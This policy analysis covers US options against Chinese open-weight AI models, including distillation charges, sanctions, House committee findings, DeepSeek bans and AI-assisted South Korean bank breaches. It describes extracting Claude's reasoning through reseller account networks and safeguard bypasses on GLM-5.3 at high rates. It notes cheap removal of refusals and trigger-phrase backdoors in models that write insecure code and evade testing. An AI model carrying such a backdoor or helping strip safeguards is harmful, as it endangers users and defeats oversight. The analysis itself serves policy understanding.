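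Governments may therefore still be able to restrict a model after publication through the services that host it. Some of these, such as Hugging Face, distribute the files, while cloud companies run a model and sell access to it. The US government could order companies under its jurisdiction to remove a model, or punish them for offering it. Lawfare reports that the American debate now includes making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that more than 230 technology companies and organisations had signed the industry letter against broad restrictions. Adding a developer to the Entity List could also make hosts wary of dealing with it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* more generally favours focusing more on cloud services, APIs and security controls than on chips.

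An order to American hosts would work best on large, law-abiding companies that want reliable service. It would do little to stop a hostile government or a criminal group, which could keep a private copy or download one from ModelScope in China. Foreign cloud companies could also keep running the model. American businesses might therefore lose a cheap tool while the people the government fears could still use it. Gomes similarly argues that restrictions in general push people towards services that nobody monitors if there is no supervised alternative. Hosting controls can still slow the spread of a model, which gives defenders more time.

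### A closed model at home and an open model abroad

The June order shows how much power a government has over a closed model made by a domestic company. Commerce could act without a new law, a court order or a strong legal argument. Once the dispute ended, it could restore access to the model, first for selected organisations and then for everyone.

The US government had no equivalent way to stop Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model in Anthropic's comparison, because its developer, Moonshot, is in Beijing and users already have the weights. China could have prevented the release but could not reverse it. The government with the most reason to worry about a foreign open model is therefore likely to have fewer ways to stop it than the developer's own government.

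This difference gives foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. The National Law Review reports that French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both American companies and the economies that build on American AI. His warning applies less to open models that buyers run on their own hardware, though a company that rents one from an American cloud provider could still lose access if the US government ordered the provider to cut it off.

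## The distillation charges and the threat of US sanctions

The US government cannot recall a Chinese model's weights, but it can punish the company that published them. During 2026 American officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs, and said that sanctions were possible. By mid-November they had imposed none for distillation. Most of the available penalties would affect a company's next model more than the ones people have already downloaded.

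### From a company's complaint to a Treasury warning

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic followed on 23 February with a more detailed charge in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By its count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

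Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms, and that it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

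In a White House memo on 23 April, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He promised to share information with American AI companies and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

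On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes the post.

The accusations grew on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since 2024, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.AI).

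Two days later Anthropic published much larger numbers and named seven companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic had told two senators in June that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic had at first found only part of it.

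Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 requests, mostly from its own customers, to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. This would be serious for those customers whether or not Moonshot trained on the answers, because their questions would have gone to a company they had not chosen.

### The replies from the companies and Beijing

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February charge when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot later told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested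 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Zhipu did not comment.

Chinese officials have been more conciliatory in private than in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments, according to an American official quoted by The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

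On 27 July MOFCOM called the American position "AI hegemony". China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that the distillation charge has no factual or legal basis, that Chinese models came out around the same time as leading American ones, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry repeated in September that the charge had no factual or legal basis, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

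The timing argument is weak, because a developer can start collecting answers from a new model the day it is released. The ministry is right that Americans use Chinese models in this way too, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids customers from training competing systems on Claude without permission.

Distillation itself is not illegal. If Anthropic's account is correct, the developers broke its terms of service and deceived it about who they were. It is less clear whether they stole intellectual property, the condition Bessent attached to his threat of sanctions.

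### What distillation adds and what it cannot supply

To distil a model through an API, a developer sends it many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The first model is the teacher and the second the student. Suppose the teacher answers prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

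where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to answer similar prompts as the teacher would.

A few thousand good answers from one model can be useful for training another. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A developer pays for each difficult answer once and can reuse it in later training.

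A student model can learn more from answers that show the teacher's reasoning than from results alone, because it can learn the steps as well. Companies such as Anthropic therefore try to protect this reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. It says that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Grading helps with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers, the teacher only scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

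These methods belong to post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. They cannot replace pretraining, the much larger earlier stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from trillions of tokens of text. If the average exchange with Claude held 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleged in February would total 80 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of a pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 2.5%.

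A student model also needs enough ability of its own to use what it copies, and distillation does not supply the chips or engineering for that. Kratsios himself wrote that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He complained that they can seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. This would fit the weaker results of open models on private tests, though distillation is not the only possible cause.

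### How much of China's progress it explains

There is fairly strong evidence, some of it from the developers themselves, that Chinese developers collect the outputs of American models for training. For an article published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described how they had trained smaller Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But such papers mostly concern older American models and small Chinese ones, and they do not prove that anyone used fake accounts to copy the newest models.

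The public has to rely on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government for evidence of distillation. Anthropic has not published the account records that would let outsiders check its attributions. It also has an interest in the result because it supports chip controls. Critics cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and Anthropic answers that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Still, several companies and three federal agencies have made similar charges, and it seems unlikely that they are all wrong about the accounts.

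It is much less certain how much the collected outputs contributed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security favours sanctions but concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any particular developer. The number of exchanges does not settle this either, because it does not show how many answers a developer kept. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the developers could do.

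Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, this suggests that Zhipu relied heavily enough on the outputs of American models for reduced access to help delay a flagship model. But that same month Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers refine their models and catch up sooner, but it has not been shown to be the main cause of their progress.

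### What each penalty would do

| Penalty | What it restricts | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of American chips, software and technology to the developer | None |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings between Americans and the developer | Copies still work, but American users face legal uncertainty |
| Import or transaction ban | Buying, hosting or using named models in the United States, depending on the wording | Could make American use illegal, with no effect on copies abroad |
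| Limits on cloud access | The developer's use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres | None |

The Entity List is an export control, under which an American supplier needs a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules. Americans may still download a listed developer's weights, although ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as blocking American access to the company's technology. The developer may also still download American weights, because published technology is exempt. American cloud providers and model platforms that do business with the developer would have to check more carefully what they send it, and some might end the relationship to avoid the trouble.

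Blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would go much further. The Treasury would freeze the developer's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the developer. Just Security expects this to affect payments, hosting and licensing, and to raise hard questions for American companies whose products use Chinese weights. A company that downloaded a model under a permissive licence and owes the developer nothing would have the best case for continuing to use it. Moonshot's large resellers would have a weaker case because they need a contract with the company. The Treasury could reduce the disruption by issuing general licences or allowing time to wind down contracts.

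A transaction ban is the only one of the four penalties that could clearly be written to cover continued use. The Commerce Department has powers over foreign technology in American supply chains, and its officials circulated draft rules to use them against Chinese open models. The drafts did not advance because other officials feared the effect on innovation. A ban would also face a legal challenge, since these powers rest on the same emergency law as Treasury sanctions, and that law protects "informational materials". In 2020 judges blocked Commerce's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly on that ground. Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce against people who run a renamed copy in private. An import ban at the border would do little because the files arrive over the internet.

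Limits on cloud access affect future models. Chinese developers have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of such computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies whether or not a company has used distillation, and it may hurt developers more than a listing would. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that a complete loss of overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

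### Zhipu after the Entity List

Zhipu's case is the best evidence of how being put on the US Entity List affects a company that publishes weights. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for its alleged role in China's military modernisation, more than a year before the distillation charges. Nineteen months after the listing, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company had held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because it was worried about the model's hacking skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published its assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to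 The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag.

Other testers also found the model capable. The security company Irregular reported that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted Mythos model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's article on these tests, adds that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but CAISI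 had found in July that the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing exploits. The House Committee on Homeland Security estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, entirely on Huawei processors. The listing may have influenced the company's choice of chips, but it is hard to credit it with the change because the general chip controls already kept the best Nvidia chips from every Chinese developer. Zhipu also seems less independent than the report suggests, because the new rule on overseas computing could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

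Otherwise, Zhipu carried on much as before. It raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which an export control does not prevent, and it posts its weights on Hugging Face, an American platform. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu also ran 273 fraudulent accounts and had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in June and July 2026. It says Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's strongest model, Fable, and turned to older Claude models when it could not get past Fable's defences.

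GLM-5.3 shows another limit of a penalty aimed at hardware. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training. Post-training usually needs far less computing power than building a new base model, so a shortage of chips slows it less. It is also the stage at which distillation helps most, and the alleged extraction happened in the two months before the release. That timing fits the charge but does not prove it. In the model card, Zhipu attributes the cyber skills to more post-training in general and says they developed faster than it expected.

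The listing could not have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3, because it restricts only what Americans send to the company. At most it made the model slower or more expensive to build. Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek over distillation would probably work the same way, though listing Moonshot would also give American cloud companies a reason to avoid the company just as it is asking them for a share of their revenue.

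### Why Washington has held back

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In mid-November, Reuters reported in Hindustan Times that officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the charges, but were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because this was less likely to anger industry or Beijing.

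Washington had few good moments diplomatically to introduce a new blacklist. Kratsios issued his memo three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in May, and the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Both governments were also trying to preserve the understandings from their trade talks, although Washington had imposed a further 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods in July.

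MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures" against any American action that substantially harmed Chinese interests, but did not name them. China could retaliate by using its own blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, to bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. It could also delay exports of rare earths and, if its draft controls on AI become final, withhold new models from American users. China has taken none of these steps over distillation, but the possibility adds to the risks of a penalty whose benefits are doubtful.

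American companies also have reasons to object to sanctions. Airbnb runs part of its customer service on Qwen, and China's Ministry of Commerce says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off Chinese open models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". He has long favoured open models, but the accusation is awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI because they would gain customers if Chinese models became harder to use.

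Penalties might also achieve little. Just Security cites an analysis that finds a few Chinese developers extract capabilities, while the rest acquire them from published methods and weights. Blacklisting those few would leave the others free to build on what is already public.

Fear of angering Beijing cannot fully explain why Washington has not sanctioned the Chinese developers, because it let its chip rule on overseas computing take effect on the second day of the Shenzhen summit. One likely reason is that sanctions might stop Americans from using Chinese models, whereas the chip rule does not. Officials may also find the threat of sanctions more useful than sanctions themselves, since they can offer to drop the threat if the developers stop the alleged distillation.

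By early December there was no sign of sanctions for distillation. The effects that analysts described to VOA came from the computing rule and the American companies' own defences. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers covered by the rule need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and Commerce will decide case by case. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Anthropic now stops users from editing the history of a conversation, which is one way of drawing out Claude's reasoning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the companies' defences to affect intermediate releases first and the computing limits to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

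Congress may push the administration further. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House in April, would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who has carried out extraction attacks and who supplied the accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on adding each one to the Entity List. The president could also impose blocking sanctions on the attackers but would not have to. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

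## Limits on using Chinese models in the United States and elsewhere

Most penalties on Chinese developers would leave American companies free to run the models they have already downloaded. The House committees that see China's release of open weights as a strategy to create dependence spent seven months in 2026 studying how American companies use the models, and concluded that the government should limit some of that use. The bans already in force are narrower and single out DeepSeek, mainly because its app and website send data to China, according to officials.

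### What the House committees examined

Two House committees, on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models on 29 April 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the letters asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had with the developers. Moolenaar told Jones that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk", a claim the investigation had not yet established.

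The committees later added DoorDash and published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. They drew on documents, written answers and briefings from the three companies, and on classified briefings and private meetings with officials, academics and industry. They also consulted American frontier developers, whose models compete with the Chinese ones. Some of the evidence is in a classified annex, so the public cannot check it.

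The strongest evidence concerns how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American providers' infrastructure. An assistant that relies on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash said it had authorised 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. The committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law in the part of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed.

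The committees drew five findings from this and other material, and some go well beyond what the companies told them.

| Finding | Evidence the committees cite | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track | Three companies' accounts, and China's 41% share of a year's downloads | That the three companies resemble many others |
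| Cost, customisation and performance drive adoption, and there is no competitive American alternative | The companies' reasons, and a ranking in which the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones | That other companies choose for the same reasons |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models, and American companies help supply training data | Federal accusations of distillation, and a press estimate that data-labelling companies earn $500 million a year from Chinese developers | How much this material improved the models |
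| Open release is a deliberate strategy to create dependence | State policies and funding, low prices and stricter new licences | That Beijing directs the releases for this purpose |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss them | Tests of cyber skills, studies of insecure code and the cheap removal of safeguards | That the models American companies run contain hidden dangers |

The first two findings are the best supported. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War As US Firms Flock To* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that 60% of American requests in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate use, because OpenRouter does not record models that companies run themselves. The data could also overstate use, because OpenRouter's users are not typical buyers. The committees also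 found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, but they did not estimate the cost to a company of running an open model on its own machines.

The fifth finding combines two dangers. The committees report that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. This is a reason to worry about criminals who download the model, but it is weak evidence of danger to Airbnb's customers, because a company that summarises support calls has no reason to remove the safeguards.

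### What the committees want to restrict

The House report makes twelve recommendations. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process. They would also bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that recipients of federal cybersecurity grants could not spend the money on such models. The committees also propose regular government tests of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a national programme to build American open models.

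According to press accounts, these proposals would let ordinary companies keep using Chinese models outside government work and critical infrastructure. Opinion outside Congress is also mostly against a general ban. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that a ban could weaken American competition because start-ups and scientists regularly use open models, and wants the government to "regulate conduct, not code". CNAS (2026), another think tank, takes the threat more seriously and wants the United States to act directly against China's developers, but it also rejects a ban and asks for better evidence of the risks. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies has less faith in companies left to themselves, and told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, that they will always ignore security "in pursuit of a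 lower front end cost".

### A Chinese app and Chinese weights on American servers

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to a server that the company controls. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* explains that the company stores data in China, where the government has wide legal powers to demand it. The service also collects personal details and can track a user's device. In April 2025 the House select committee called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

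When a customer writes to Airbnb's assistant, the text goes to a server that an American provider runs. The server hosts the Qwen model, which Alibaba trained, but Alibaba does not receive the text. A model's weights cannot open network connections by themselves, and the software around them determines which connections the model can use.

Airbnb relied on this difference when Reuters asked about its use of Qwen. In the article carried by Hindustan Times, the company said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it runs a limited number of Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keeps data and operations separate. Airbnb did not say how much of its work uses Qwen, so outsiders cannot check the first claim. The use of separate American providers is a good answer to the fear that customers' data goes to China. Replying to the broader argument,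 Moolenaar said that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure, and he is also right.

Some of these risks come from how a company sets up the model. An attacker can hide harmful code in certain types of model file, and a model that can browse the web or run commands could send data out if someone manipulates it. DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats, checks each file against a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and treats the model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted. These precautions make sense for a model from any country.

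They would not reveal a change the developer made during training. A developer could, for example, train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then to write code with a security hole. Testers who never used the phrase would not find the problem. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This shows that a model's flaws can depend on the topic, but not that anyone introduced them deliberately. Training the models to avoid certain subjects might also have made their code less secure.

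Uren finds the committees' case on security "a bit handwavy", because their warning about problems that tests may miss applies to any AI system. His criticism is largely fair. Bot Mutiny's account of the fifth finding mentions no deliberate backdoor in any model. Still, the developer's country affects how likely a backdoor is, since Chinese companies answer to a government with reasons to spy on American businesses. A bank or a power company could reasonably reject a Chinese model because of this risk, even if a travel company accepts it.

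Running a Chinese model on an American server also doesn't remove its political bias, because the bias is part of what the model learned. The committees told Airbnb in April that Chinese systems may "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. Such bias would do more harm in a news or education product than in a summary of a customer complaint. Companies can reduce it by fine-tuning the model, but they have to know where to look for it.

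A company that runs Chinese weights also depends on a Chinese developer for the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as giving away the weights and selling the products around them. Airbnb is less exposed to this approach because it buys its hosting from American companies.

### The September advisory and the disclosure plan

The committees' third finding relies heavily on the charges that three federal agencies made against six Chinese developers in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The word "likely" shows that the agencies are making a judgement about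 what the government knew, and alleging that it knew is a weaker charge than alleging that it directed the extraction.

Some details in the advisory call for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, so the advisory may be wrong only about the dates. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for others to use.

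The agencies' three immediate recommendations are for American AI developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information with one another. The three do not include a call for companies such as Airbnb to stop running Chinese weights. Whether a model was distilled from Claude also has little bearing on whether it is safe to run, except that a distilled model may not have learned to refuse the requests Claude refuses.

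In November, officials were considering a plan that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

Disclosure would help customers and give the government a better idea of how many companies use these models. But most customers probably want to know whether their data goes to China, and they could not learn that from a notice that a company "uses Chinese AI". A useful notice would name the model and its operator. The government would also need to disclose its own use. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

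### Government bans and what they cover

The broadest American ban is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS made it public only in October. It is based on a 2018 law on supply-chain security and does not cover defence procurement, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

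Agencies must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording probably covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, even though most of the department's reasons concern data going to China. DHS also said that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department's evidence was research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which does not show whether the weights are flawed.

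DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. An agency could therefore comply by replacing a DeepSeek model with Alibaba's Qwen, although Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese laws. The House committees want to prevent such substitutions by extending the ban to all Chinese models.

Earlier American limits mostly applied to government devices. A Pentagon agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Several states, including Texas, Virginia and New York, did the same. Governments elsewhere issued rules on DeepSeek in the same weeks, but the rules differ in who must follow them.

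| Place | Measure | Covers the app and hosted service? | Covers downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DHS order to civilian agencies, July 2026 | Yes | Probably, inside other companies' products |
| Australia | Direction to federal government bodies, February 2025 | Yes, on government systems and devices | Possibly, because it also names DeepSeek "products" |
| Taiwan | Ban for public bodies, early 2025 | Yes | Unclear, since a main concern was data leaving Taiwan |
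| South Korea | Blocks at several ministries, and a suspension of new app downloads from February to April 2025 | Yes, but the public suspension was temporary and left existing users alone | No |
| Italy | Data protection authority's order against processing Italian users' data, January 2025 | Yes, for the general public | No |

Italy and South Korea went furthest in limiting what private citizens could use, but they used privacy law, which applies to companies that collect personal data. A person who runs DeepSeek's weights on a home computer sends the company nothing, so a privacy regulator has no data collection to stop. Procurement rules can cover the weights because a government may refuse to buy a product for almost any security reason, but these rules bind only agencies and their suppliers.

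### The South Korean bank breaches

The committees present a series of attacks on South Korean financial companies as an early warning. Seven companies reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people within days of one another in late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The stolen data included names, income and loan limits. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language open-source tool that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in computer systems and plan how to break in.

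In findings published on 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to run ARTEX. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money. In one session the attacker asked for help with the résumé of a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, warned against assuming that China was behind the attacks, since anyone can download and modify these models.

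A South Korean ban on using Chinese models would almost certainly not have prevented the breaches, because the attack did not depend on the banks using those models. Investigators believed the attacker was abroad, where the ban would not apply, and a criminal would be unlikely to obey it anyway. The attacker could also have used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which ARTEX can connect to, although those companies could have closed the attacker's accounts if they had noticed the attack. It is not publicly known whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's weights privately or paid for a hosted version, which the provider could also have cut off.

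A restriction on publishing the weights might have made the attack slower or more expensive, but only if China had imposed it before release. The banks could also have done more to protect themselves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks in Korea's financial* reports that regulators blamed weak authentication and found that the companies kept too much data. Shinhan Bank took more than 15 hours to detect its breach, and KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68. A broad ban could even weaken banks' security if it took cheap models away from the people who test their defences.

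The developer of ARTEX stopped updating the tool after the attacks, according to The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). Because the tool is open source, existing copies still work. Existing copies of DeepSeek's model, which CrowdStrike has linked to attacks in 14 countries, would also keep working if DeepSeek stopped updating the model.

### Renamed models and the cost of replacing them

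Even a ban limited to a government's own systems requires the government to identify which products use Chinese models. Anysphere sold Composer 2 as its own model, and the public learned that it was built on a Chinese one only after an independent developer recognised the base model. A company that bought the product before then could have declared in good faith that it used no Chinese AI. Investigators who have a model's weights can compare them with those of a suspected original, but a customer who uses the model through an API sees only its answers, which are a poor guide to its origin if it has been heavily fine-tuned.

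Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that federal contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used DeepSeek products. They must report anything they find within three business days. Even an honest supplier may not know which model its own supplier started from, so a bill of materials would help only if every company in the chain kept accurate records.

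It is also unclear how much Chinese material makes a model Chinese. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen clearly counts, but Inkling, whose early training data came partly from Kimi K2.5, is harder to classify. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could arguably cover such a model, or even ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. A narrow definition would let companies sell a Chinese model under a new name, while a broad one would cover products that retain little of the original model's behaviour. Testing products for the behaviour that concerns the government would avoid some of these disputes, but it would miss behaviour set off by triggers that the testers had not thought of.

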